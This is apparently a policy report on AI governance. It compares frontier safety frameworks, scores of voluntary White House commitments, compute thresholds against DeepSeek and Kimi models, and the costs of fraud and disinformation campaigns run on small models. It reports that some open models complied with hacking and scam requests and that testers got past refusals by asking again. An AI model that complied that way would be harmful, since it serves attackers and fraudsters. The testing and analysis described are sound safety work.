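The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, are more specific. Sixteen companies agreed to publish a safety framework and four more joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Each framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep the risks below them. If the company could not do so, it would not develop or release the model.

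The commitments contain no compute threshold, so a company could sign whatever the size of its models, and several signatories were not leading developers. The companies gave themselves until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks. METR counted twelve frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not published one that METR recognised.

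Four of the twelve frameworks came from companies that few would place at the frontier, and none of the four is known to have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP. Not all four companies are small. Magic is an American start-up that builds models for programming, and Cohere is a Canadian start-up that sells mainly to businesses. Naver runs South Korea's largest search engine, and G42 is a technology group in Abu Dhabi with close links to the state. METR checked all twelve frameworks for nine common elements.

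| Element of the framework | Magic | Cohere | Naver | G42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Security for model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on access or use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting a release | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full ability | No | No | No | Yes |
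| When to run evaluations | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Oversight of the framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Plan for updating it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

G42's framework has all nine elements, more than Amazon's, xAI's or Nvidia's. A company evidently does not need the strongest models to write a framework that is complete on paper.

### What would trigger their safeguards

Magic's policy is the most concrete. It lists four threats: cyberattacks, automated AI research, models that copy themselves and survive on their own, and possibly biological weapons. For each, it describes a model ability that would call for strong protection. For biological weapons, this is the ability to enable a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent or an expert to make a new kind of biological threat.

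Magic had not written detailed tests for these abilities when it published the policy, so it set an earlier trigger. If one of its models scores above 50% on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems, Magic must build a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before much further development or a public release.

An early trigger of this kind suits a small company because it postpones the expensive work until the company has a model worth testing, but still commits the company to doing it then. Programming skill is a reasonable warning sign for hacking, though a poor one for biology. However, a fixed score becomes outdated quickly. A result above 50% was impressive in mid-2024, but many freely available models have since passed it, so any programming model good enough to compete would now set off the trigger. Magic tests its own models at the end of training, so outsiders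 would learn that one had passed 50% only if Magic announced it or released the model.

G42's framework bases its thresholds on what a model can do rather than on benchmark scores. A model crosses one if it gives a person with only an introductory knowledge of biology enough help to develop a biological weapon, and another if it makes it easier to design new weapons that could do far more damage. The framework also covers offensive hacking. Because these thresholds describe the harm directly, they will not go out of date as a benchmark score does. But the company that wants to release the model is the first to judge whether its advice would have been enough for a beginner.

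Naver's framework calls for evaluating its most advanced systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold. It covers loss of control and misuse such as biochemical weapons. The schedule is useful because the company must run evaluations even if its models never come close to danger, and because outsiders can ask whether a given evaluation took place. The framework has no capability threshold, so it is less clear which result would stop a release.

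Cohere's framework sets no trigger for its safeguards. They have to operate from the day a model goes on sale, because even a small model can already contribute to the harms the framework covers, such as malware and insecure code. For a company in Cohere's position, this may do more good than a promise about pandemic agents. But Cohere has not said in advance which test result would make it stop, so customers have no commitment of that kind to hold it to.

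It is not publicly known whether any of the four companies has reached a trigger. METR compares the commitments in the frameworks, and each company uses its own evaluations to determine whether a threshold applies. Outsiders cannot distinguish a company that tested its models and found nothing from one that never ran the tests. A one-page statement after each major release, with the test date and result, would be enough to tell them apart.

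METR still listed all four frameworks in December 2025. Its list gives later version numbers for the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind but none for these four, although all four include plans for updates. This is weak evidence that the original texts were still current, since a company can revise a document without numbering it. Magic's 50% trigger most needs updating.

### Scoring the White House commitments

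The commitments that companies made to the White House have been checked more systematically. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. President Trump did not undo these commitments when he rescinded Executive Order 14110.

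*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all sixteen companies. It divides the eight commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the original text. A company gets one point for an indicator if its own public documents show that it did what it promised, and zero otherwise.

| Commitment | Indicators |
|---|---|
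| Testing models by attacking them (red-teaming) | 3 |
| Sharing information on risks | 4 |
| Security for model weights | 3 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 2 |
| Marking AI-generated content | 4 |
| Public reporting | 7 |
| Research on risks to society | 4 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 3 |

The team read the companies' reports, policies and research papers, and used an AI search tool to find documents it had missed. It ignored leaks and press coverage and counted only what companies had published by 31 December 2024, so the scores leave out anything published in the nearly two years since.

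The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), and Apple scored lowest, with four (13%). The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The other five, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, together earned about eight of the 48 points available to all sixteen.

Early signatories scored higher than later ones. Secondary accounts of the study put the average at 69.0% for the July 2023 group and 44.6% for the September group, which is consistent with the paper's overall average once Apple is included. The six highest scorers were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, and each scored at least 60%.

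### Why a low score need not mean bad faith

The gap in how well the signatories kept their promises is better described as one between companies whose main AI business is building leading general-purpose models and companies that do something else. The July and September groups do not divide by size. The July group included Inflection, a start-up, while the September group included Nvidia, IBM and Salesforce. The lowest score belongs to Apple, one of the largest companies in the world.

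The scoring method explains part of it. A zero means the researchers did not find enough evidence in the company's documents. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without publishing proof, and that only one of the eight commitments required publication. Suppose two companies each fulfil 20 of the 30 indicators. The first has a policy team and documents 18 of them, while the second has ten employees and documents nine. The first scores 60% and the second 30%, even though they fulfilled the same number.

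Scores for weight security depend heavily on what companies publish. Cohere, Meta and Nvidia all scored zero on the evidence up to the end of 2024. A year later, METR found that the frameworks of all three covered the subject. The companies may have improved their security in the meantime or only written down what they already did, and the score would rise either way. Companies also have a good reason to keep some details private, because a full description of their defences would help a thief.

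Some of the promises are also a poor fit for some companies. Wang and colleagues give the example of weight security at companies that mostly do not develop models. The rubric scores every company on the same 30 indicators, whatever its products. Two of these concern marks that identify AI-generated sound and images, so a company that sells only a text model has little chance of earning those points.

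The July and September 2023 White House commitments covered different models. The July commitments applied to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4. When the second group signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the best one the company itself had made. Read literally, the July wording would have covered no models from a company that stayed behind the frontier, while the September wording covered any model that improved on the company's own best, however weak that was.

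The September wording is an alternative to a compute threshold that makes a company test its models as they improve, which gives it practice at testing. It would have worked well for a start-up whose models were growing. It would also have required companies to test for nuclear and biological risks when a new model was only slightly better than a weak predecessor.

None of this shows that the low scorers are sincere, because a firm that did nothing and a firm that did the work quietly would both have scored close to zero. A high score also doesn't prove that a company changed its behaviour, since OpenAI might have earned most of its 25 points without signing anything. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did for each part of it and what they would not have done otherwise. For a small company, that report could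 be two pages long, and it would be better evidence of the value of signing than the score is.

### When a company breaks a voluntary promise

The commitments themselves carry no penalties. The White House set up no system to monitor what companies did, and no official body could punish the Seoul signatories that missed their deadline. The main direct consequence of breaking a commitment was embarrassment, which is minor for a company that journalists rarely write about. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to be taking significant action even when it changes nothing.

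Consumer-protection law can add a legal penalty if the company repeats the promise to its customers. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive practices. The Commission considers a statement deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision, even if the company did not intend to deceive. It has long applied this rule to voluntary promises about privacy. In 2014, for example, it acted against Snapchat, which had told users that their messages would disappear even though recipients could save them.

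The same reasoning would cover a developer that advertises that it runs a biological-weapons test before every release and then skips it. A claim about the past or present, such as "We tested this model in March," is the easiest to challenge because it is either true or false. A promise about the future is harder to challenge because plans can change for honest reasons. It becomes deceptive if the company never intended to keep it or keeps advertising it after dropping the practice.

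The remedy may be more useful than a fine. Snapchat paid nothing, because the Commission generally cannot fine a company for a first deception under section 5. But the company had to accept outside assessments of its privacy programme for twenty years and could be fined if it broke the settlement. A similar order against an AI developer would make a voluntary promise binding and have an outsider check that the developer kept it.

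Under the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a company that tells consumers it is bound by a voluntary code of conduct and then breaks the code can be found to have misled them. The commitment must be firm and verifiable rather than aspirational, and the breach must be likely to affect what an average consumer buys. British consumer law developed from the same directive.

By that standard, many AI safety promises are too vague to enforce. One White House indicator is whether a company "empowers" its trust and safety teams, and a lawyer would struggle to prove that it had not. G42's biological threshold is more definite, but experts could disagree about whether a model had reached it. A court could check a commitment like Magic's 50% score. Wang and colleagues want future commitments to be precise for much the same reason. But a precise promise creates more legal risk than a vague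 one, so a cautious lawyer may advise a start-up to remove such a number.

The European directive protects consumers, but companies such as Cohere sell mainly to other businesses. Those customers would have to rely on their contracts or on the general law against misrepresentation, and would usually need to show that the promise influenced their decision to buy.

A small company may go unpunished even for a clear breach. Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without going to court first. The maximum fine is £300,000 or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so it is £300,000 for any company with a turnover below £3 million. If the chance that the authority discovers the deception and acts is one in ten, the expected fine for such a company is at most £30,000. An insincere start-up that expects the promise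 to bring in more business than that would still gain by making it.

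## DeepSeek and other strong models trained with little compute

Voluntary safety work matters most for strong models that took little compute to train, and the best-known examples come from DeepSeek. In early 2025, this Chinese company came close to matching the best American models with a model that took far less than 10^25 FLOP to train, and it let anyone download that model.

### The arithmetic for V3 and R1

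DeepSeek released a language model called V3 in December 2024. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which consists of many sub-networks and sends each token through only a few of them. It has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for any one token, and those 37 billion "active" parameters are the P in the standard formula. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so:

C ≈ 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

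DeepSeek-V3's training compute is a third of the European threshold for systemic risk and a thirtieth of California's. Calculating it from the full parameter count would mistakenly give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, well above the European threshold.

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, which it made from V3 by reinforcement learning. The model attempted problems with checkable answers, and training strengthened the reasoning that led to correct ones. In a trial version called R1-Zero, the score on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, estimates that the reinforcement learning stage used a fifth as much compute as V3's main training run, which brings R1's total to about 4 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

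In DeepSeek's own tests, the finished R1 scored 79.8% on that competition, and OpenAI's o1, fully released the month before, scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%. R1 had caught up with the models the public could use, but OpenAI, the leading laboratory, had already announced a stronger one, o3. A regulator looking only at FLOP would have had no more reason to examine R1 than to examine a mediocre model trained with the same amount of compute.

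### Which lines the 2026 models cross

American export controls have kept the most advanced chips from Chinese developers. Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, said, "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Chinese training runs have still grown.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives parameter and token counts for two models, and Moonshot's *Kimi K2* (2025) gives them for one. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Moonshot trained the next version, K2.5, on another 15 trillion tokens. The active parameter counts for the two newest models come from Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* and from Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (2026). The estimates for those two models assume 33 trillion training tokens, the same number DeepSeek used for V4-Pro.

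| Open-weight model | Active parameters | Tokens | Main training run (FLOP) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 5.9 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (April 2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | No |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (April 2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Probably, counting later training |
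| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 104 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 2.1 × 10^25 | Almost certainly |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 16 billion | 33 trillion (assumed) | 3.2 × 10^24 | Probably not |

All six models are probably below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. Kimi K3 would reach it only after training on about 160 trillion tokens, five times as many as V4-Pro was trained on. It would pass 10^25 after 16 trillion, barely more than Moonshot used to train K2 a year earlier.

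V4-Pro's main training run used 3% less compute than the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so whether the model crosses it depends on what other training counts. According to *DeepSeek V4*, an independent comparison of the company's models, the training after the main run of an earlier model, V3.2, used more than 10% as much compute as the main run. A similar share would bring V4-Pro to about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission counts this later training but allows an error of 30%, so DeepSeek could in good faith report a figure on either side of the threshold.

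If V4-Pro and Kimi K3 are above the EU's compute threshold, their developers must meet the EU's frontier duties when they offer the models there, despite the exemption for open-source models. Neither developer has signed the EU code of practice. Enforcement would also depend on the companies' own compute figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that no jurisdiction has an independent technical means of checking them. This is a bigger problem when the chips are in China and the developer has little business in Europe.

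### Why compute and ability come apart

This is partly because developers keep finding better algorithms. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval: five to fourteen months).

Moonshot's claimed efficiency gain is close to the middle of that range. According to Tom's Hardware, the company claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. That corresponds to a halving every nine months, although it is one company's figure for one pair of models.

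If this were the only change, regulators could keep up by revising the threshold now and then, as Epoch AI notes. But they would have to guess how far to lower it. To cover the same level of ability after two years, a threshold of 10^26 would have to fall to about 1.3 × 10^25 on the central estimate of progress, 3.6 × 10^24 at the fast end, or 3 × 10^25 at the slow end.

Reasoning training of the kind DeepSeek used for R1 is harder to adjust for, because it improves ability much more per operation than the main training run does. A regulator who adds up all the FLOP gives both kinds equal weight. In Epoch AI's comparison of OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which was probably built from it, scores rose from 48% to 77% on a graduate-level science test and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. Using the same compute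 to extend the original training would have made almost no difference.

In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting mainly the compute used in the large initial training run, partly to avoid measuring a model again after every round of fine-tuning. That was sensible when later training stages were small. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of a leading model's total. By October 2026 the highest-ranked open-weight model was Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Brand and Lambert report that it uses the same base model as the previous version but far more reinforcement learning.

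Distillation trains a student model to match a teacher model, and the student's compute count leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In an early example that Epoch AI cites, DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute. DeepSeek now uses a form of distillation internally. It trains separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and programming, then trains a single V4 model to match them.

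Just Security accuses Chinese developers of distilling American models. American developers also use Chinese models to build their own. Fortune reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model, and Brand and Lambert note that Nvidia's Nemotron models have long relied on DeepSeek's models. *On Kimi K3* suggests that distillation explains less of K3's performance than critics think, because the model performs about as well as one would expect for its size.

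Synthetic data, meaning training material generated by a model, raises a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that generating it for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as the main training. The EU counts this compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. Neither rule neatly covers Moonshot's work on K2, where models wrote whole practice environments with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Developers also train separate reward models to grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, and the usual counts leave those out.

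Inference compute adds ability after training. DeepSeek trained V4-Flash with about a quarter of the compute it used for V4-Pro, yet found that V4-Flash did comparably well on reasoning tasks when it had longer to think. V4-Flash still trailed on factual knowledge and on the most complex tasks involving tools. Because the user decides how long the model thinks, its abilities can't be determined from training figures.

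### Hooker's and Cohere's case against thresholds

Sara Hooker, then head of the Canadian developer Cohere's research arm, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale. She concluded that a fixed compute threshold would probably fail to reduce risk.

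Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) turned her essay into advice for policymakers. It argues that better data, better architectures and refinements after training can all substitute for compute, and that the risk from a capable model also depends on its training data, its safeguards and where people use it. Cohere warns that developers may game a threshold, and that focusing on the largest models could draw safety staff away from harms already happening.

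Some of Cohere's evidence is weaker than it looks. Cohere points out that Falcon, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion. But Falcon was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, so Falcon was 22 times larger but used only about five times as much compute. The comparison mostly shows that parameter count is a bad measure. DeepSeek's R1, which appeared six months later, would have been a much better example.

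Cohere also had a stake in the argument. It competes with larger companies by selling efficient models to businesses, and two of the small models it praises, Command R+ and Aya 23, are its own. But thresholds probably exempt Cohere from the frontier duties, and a system that tested models according to their risk might cost it more.

A commentator who doesn't sell models reached a similar view that autumn. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* argues that a fixed threshold gradually covers small companies, while raising it exempts efficient models that can do what the largest ones did a year or two before. Both points have held up well, and no single threshold avoids both problems.

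### Whether danger still appears first in the largest runs

Defenders of thresholds concede much of this. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a 2024 reply to the critics, treats a threshold as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler do, for dangers not yet seen, such as substantial help for an amateur trying to build a biological weapon. It argues that those abilities will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute, and that testing every new model would mean thousands of pointless evaluations and ruin many start-ups. Epoch AI, despite its doubts, also expects frontier abilities to keep emerging in the models trained with the most compute.

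Much of the 2026 evidence supports them on which models reach new capabilities first. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that the most capable hacking models the institute has tested have always been closed, meaning that their developers keep the parameters private. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro was about eight months behind the frontier overall (CAISI, 2026), while DeepSeek's own report had put the gap at three to six months. The estimates differ because V4-Pro does best on the tests DeepSeek chose. It scored 97% on a mathematics competition, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but solved only about 32% of a set of difficult hacking puzzles, against 71% for GPT-5.5.

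Kimi K3 shows the same pattern. It scored 57.1 on a general index, close to the top model, Claude Fable 5, at 59.9, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. But in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it never took full control of a program in 41 attempts to exploit flaws in part of the Chrome browser. The best American models did so in 20 of the 41 on average. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may be the reason. If so, a model trained on another model's outputs would pick up the other's general competence more easily than its rarest skills.

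Moonshot's engineers appear to agree with the defenders about scale. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, they argue that open developers have improved the later stages of training but neglected the main training run, and will fall further behind unless that run gets bigger.

None of this supports a particular number, though, because the comparisons are between closed and open models, and developers of closed models mostly keep their training compute secret. Anthropic says that most of its 2026 Claude models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so a dangerous ability could well appear first in a leading laboratory's model that is still below California's threshold.

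The defenders' reply also concerns only the first appearance of an ability. *Transformer* doesn't say what to do when the ability spreads to smaller models, which has become the more pressing question. AISI found that open-weight models released in 2026 matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. A filter that catches the first dangerous model gives hospitals and banks a warning, but they then have perhaps half a year before anyone can download a similar model.

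AISI's simulated attack "The Last Ones" has 32 steps across a corporate network of about 20 machines and would take a human expert around 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Only four publicly released models had done so before, all of them closed. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms, so the result shows a danger mainly to small organisations with poor security.

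An attacker can also try more than once. If each attempt has an independent one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. That estimate is uncertain because the one-in-ten rate comes from a single success in ten attempts, and defenders of a real network might notice the failures. But attempts using open-weight models can be very cheap. AISI priced a full-length attempt at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

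The newest evidence is less favorable to the defenders. DeepSeek says that V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3 on several programming and hacking tests, and beat Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some, according to China Economic Review's *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (2026). V4.1-Flash came out eight weeks after K3 and, if both were trained on the same number of tokens, took less than a sixth of the compute. CAISI's experience with V4-Pro gives reason to expect that V4.1-Flash would do less well on tests that DeepSeek did not pick. Still, a regulator using the European threshold would probably examine K3 and ignore V4.1-Flash, even though V4.1-Flash may be better at hacking.

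### Promises and published tests

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed safety commitments drawn up by the AI Industry Alliance of China, a government-backed body. Among other things, they promised to test their models by attacking them and to be open about what the models can do. Z.ai, then called Zhipu, had already signed the Seoul commitments, but METR's list of twelve safety frameworks included none from a Chinese company.

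DeepSeek has published some safety testing. In its September 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it rated the model's safety without filters as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Safety improved when DeepSeek added its filters, but anyone who runs the downloaded model can leave them out.

DeepSeek published less safety information about the much stronger V4 models. *DeepSeek-V4* has sections on architecture, training, Chinese writing and office work, but none on dangerous abilities or misuse. DeepSeek may have tested for these privately, but outsiders can't tell. Despite promising openness, it has not published the safety report that would be most useful to them. Reflection's Beam, an American open-weight model whose main training run used about a third as much compute as V4-Pro's, came with risk assessments and outside testing, so developers of such models can do this work.

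### What outside testers found

Government testers have filled some of the gap. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's earlier models and reported security shortcomings and weaker performance than American models. It also tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and faking romances for money. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

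Refusals had improved only a little by 2026. V4-Pro occasionally declined a hacking task, mostly when asked to figure out how a program works from its compiled code, and AISI got past these refusals by asking again a few times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the British and American tests.

GLM-5.2 had a more mixed result. In July, CAISI (2026) judged its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and found that it would help develop working exploits. It blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to trick than other Chinese open-weight models. Z.ai evidently did some work on safeguards, but CAISI adds that people who run the model themselves can still get round them.

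These evaluations are better evidence than a company's own report because the testers had nothing to sell, although the American ones come from a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival. But they are a poor substitute for testing by the developer. CAISI published its evaluation of V4-Pro a week after DeepSeek released the model, when it was too late for anyone to withdraw it.

### What the frontier duties could change

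A full internal evaluation made little sense for the 8-billion-parameter model. For V4-Pro, the same €362,500 is about 6% of the computing cost at Heim and Koessler's prices, and the results would have been informative. After measuring how far its model got through a simulated attack, a developer could have warned the makers of vulnerable software or removed some material from the training data before the next run.

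Weight security and monitoring do little for an open-weight model, so the most important decision is whether to publish the weights, and a framework could set rules for that decision. For example, a company might promise that if a model completes "The Last Ones", it will tell the security agencies and wait a set period before publishing the weights.

Moonshot came fairly close to such an arrangement with K3, though not necessarily for safety reasons. It offered the model through its own service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes released their findings on 23 July, and the weights appeared at about that time. A gap of eleven days allowed a preliminary test but left a hospital little time to fix its software. Two or three months would have given defenders more time, and anyone could have checked whether Moonshot waited as promised.

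Waiting could hurt the developers commercially, since a rival could publish first. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* ranked the model third in the world at its release, and such a ranking does not last long. Government policy gives the developers little reason to accept the delay. Brand and Lambert describe a Chinese proposal that would require official approval before companies share frontier AI abroad but would approve open-source technology automatically. They also report that the US Department of Homeland Security has barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian contracts. The order applies to the company itself, so it is not clear that publishing better safety tests would win back any of that business.

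## Small models used for fraud, impersonation and disinformation

Criminals can do a lot of damage with models much weaker than DeepSeek's, because a model doesn't need to be good at hacking or biology to write a convincing email from a boss or imitate a grandson's voice on a call. Americans lost more than $893 million to AI-related crime in 2025, according to the FBI figure in Bacon's *AI is giving hackers an edge* (2026). Chowdhury reports in *AI investment scams cost Americans $632 million* (2026) that most of that went to investment scams. Neither figure shows which models the criminals used.

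In *Small models, big threats* (2026), Prateek Puri of the American research organisation RAND examines how people could misuse models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a quarter of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### How fast capable models are shrinking

Puri collected scores for over 5,000 open models from a public Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six tests, which cover skills such as following instructions, mathematics and graduate-level science. For each date, he took the models that had reached a given average and recorded the size that a quarter of them fell below. By this measure, the size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year, probably the year to spring 2025. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%, so 35% was respectable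 but not leading.

Puri acknowledges that benchmarks can mislead because some developers tune their models to the tests. He found similar trends on all six tests, so one unusual test doesn't explain the result, but developers could have tuned their models to all of them.

A model with a tenth of the parameters doesn't necessarily take a tenth of the compute to train, because developers now train small models on far more text. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that training data per parameter grows about threefold a year. The tenfold fall in parameter count mainly shows how much easier it has become to run a capable model.

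### The computing behind four campaigns

Puri then estimated how much computing power four kinds of campaign would require if run with small models, using real cases to set the scale.

| Campaign | Real case | What Puri simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing of employees | A 2015 fraud that cost the network company Ubiquiti over $46 million | 2,500 to 25,000 messages in 15 to 30 days |
| Disinformation | About 65,000 posts by 13,000 automated accounts around the Brexit referendum | 50,000 to 100,000 posts in 15 to 30 days |
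| Voice cloning | Phone scams that imitate a relative | A spoken reply within one or two seconds |
| Sexual deepfakes | A 2019 app that made fake nude images | 75,000 to 150,000 images in 50 to 100 days |

He measured how many operations it took to generate text, images and speech on an Nvidia V100, a data-centre chip from 2017, and added up the steps in each campaign. He repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes, message lengths and timescales. He then widened the range by a factor of ten in both directions, partly to allow for extra work such as researching the victims.

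Most of the estimates are low enough for a campaign to run on one V100 or one Apple M2 Ultra, a chip sold in desktop computers. Some of the highest estimates require more than one chip, but ten V100s are enough for every campaign, and Puri notes that they cost only thousands of dollars on eBay.

A rough calculation for the disinformation campaign gives a similar result. At two operations per parameter for each token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 8 × 10^16 operations to write 65,000 posts of 75 tokens each. The A100 chip from the first section would take about four minutes at full speed, or seven hours at 1% of it. Training the model took about nine million times as much computation.

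Running a downloaded model uses inference compute, so a law's training threshold does not affect how easily someone can run it, whether that threshold is 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

Puri's simulation measures hardware, so it doesn't show that any of the campaigns would succeed. The phishing case assumes that the attacker already controls the company's email accounts, which may be the hardest part. Matching the number of Brexit posts doesn't show that the posts changed any votes. For evidence that small models can fool people, Puri relies on other research, including an experiment in which people recognised fake faces about 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing.

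### Why a lower limit would not work

Regulators might respond by restricting access to computing power, as American export controls on chips already do. To see what a stricter limit would disrupt, Puri estimated how much computing power five legitimate kinds of work use.

| Legitimate work | Operations needed |
|---|---|
| Transcribing a day of calls at a 20-seat call centre | 10^13 to 10^14 |
| Screening a day of email for phishing at a company of 1,000 | 10^14 to 10^15 |
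| Recognising objects during four hours of autonomous driving | 10^16 to 10^17 |
| Predicting the structure of 559 proteins | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Training an advertising recommendation system once | 10^18 to 10^19 |

Puri finds that each of these needs more computation than any of the harmful campaigns. That claim seems too strong, because his own ranges for model size and post length put the disinformation campaign at between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 operations, more than the call centre or the email screening. His email figure is also too low by a factor of about twelve. He counts 800,000 tokens, but his inputs (1,000 employees, 100 emails each, 100 tokens per email) give 10 million.

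These corrections don't change the main conclusion that a limit low enough to stop the disinformation campaign would also stop the protein research and the recommendation system, and that nobody could enforce it against a person with a good laptop.

Puri argues that a harmful campaign can have a large effect even if limits on computing keep it small. The Ubiquiti fraud supports his argument, since the simulated version needed at most 25,000 messages. He accepts that such limits would help against threats such as drone swarms, where more computing means more damage. For fraud, computing is probably not the main constraint. A fraudster also needs phone numbers, social network accounts and somewhere to receive the money, all of which are easier to control than a downloaded file.

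### What small models can do in 2026

Puri acknowledged that models under 30 billion parameters might not yet be good enough for all four campaigns, but these models have improved a great deal since he collected his data. In April, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported in *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B matched OpenAI's GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting on the company's general index, eight months after GPT-5 came out. Qwen3.5 27B can run on a MacBook after quantization, which stores each parameter with less precision to save memory.

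That delay fits Epoch AI's August 2025 estimate that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the frontier models of 6 to 12 months earlier. According to *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), the top score on the Artificial Analysis index among models that fit on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro also rose, from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026, although quantization usually lowers a model's score by a few points.

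The gap looks larger on harder tests. In August, Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on the index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). Claude Opus 5 led with 63 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the version of the index introduced that autumn, the same Qwen model scored 20, against 36 for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 (Artificial Analysis, *Qwen3.8 27B*). Scores fell partly because the new tasks are harder for every model. Artificial Analysis had also been adding private test sets that developers cannot tune for, and Epoch AI had warned that small open models are especially likely to be tuned to benchmarks.

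Small models are weakest in areas that matter little for fraud and disinformation. Qwen3.5 27B did much worse than GPT-5 on factual knowledge and made more things up, which would be a problem for a doctor using it but hardly for someone promoting a fake investment fund. *Beyond Scaling* (2026) argues that small models are already good enough for routine tasks such as scheduling, summarising and operating other software, but are still far behind larger models in open-ended scientific reasoning.

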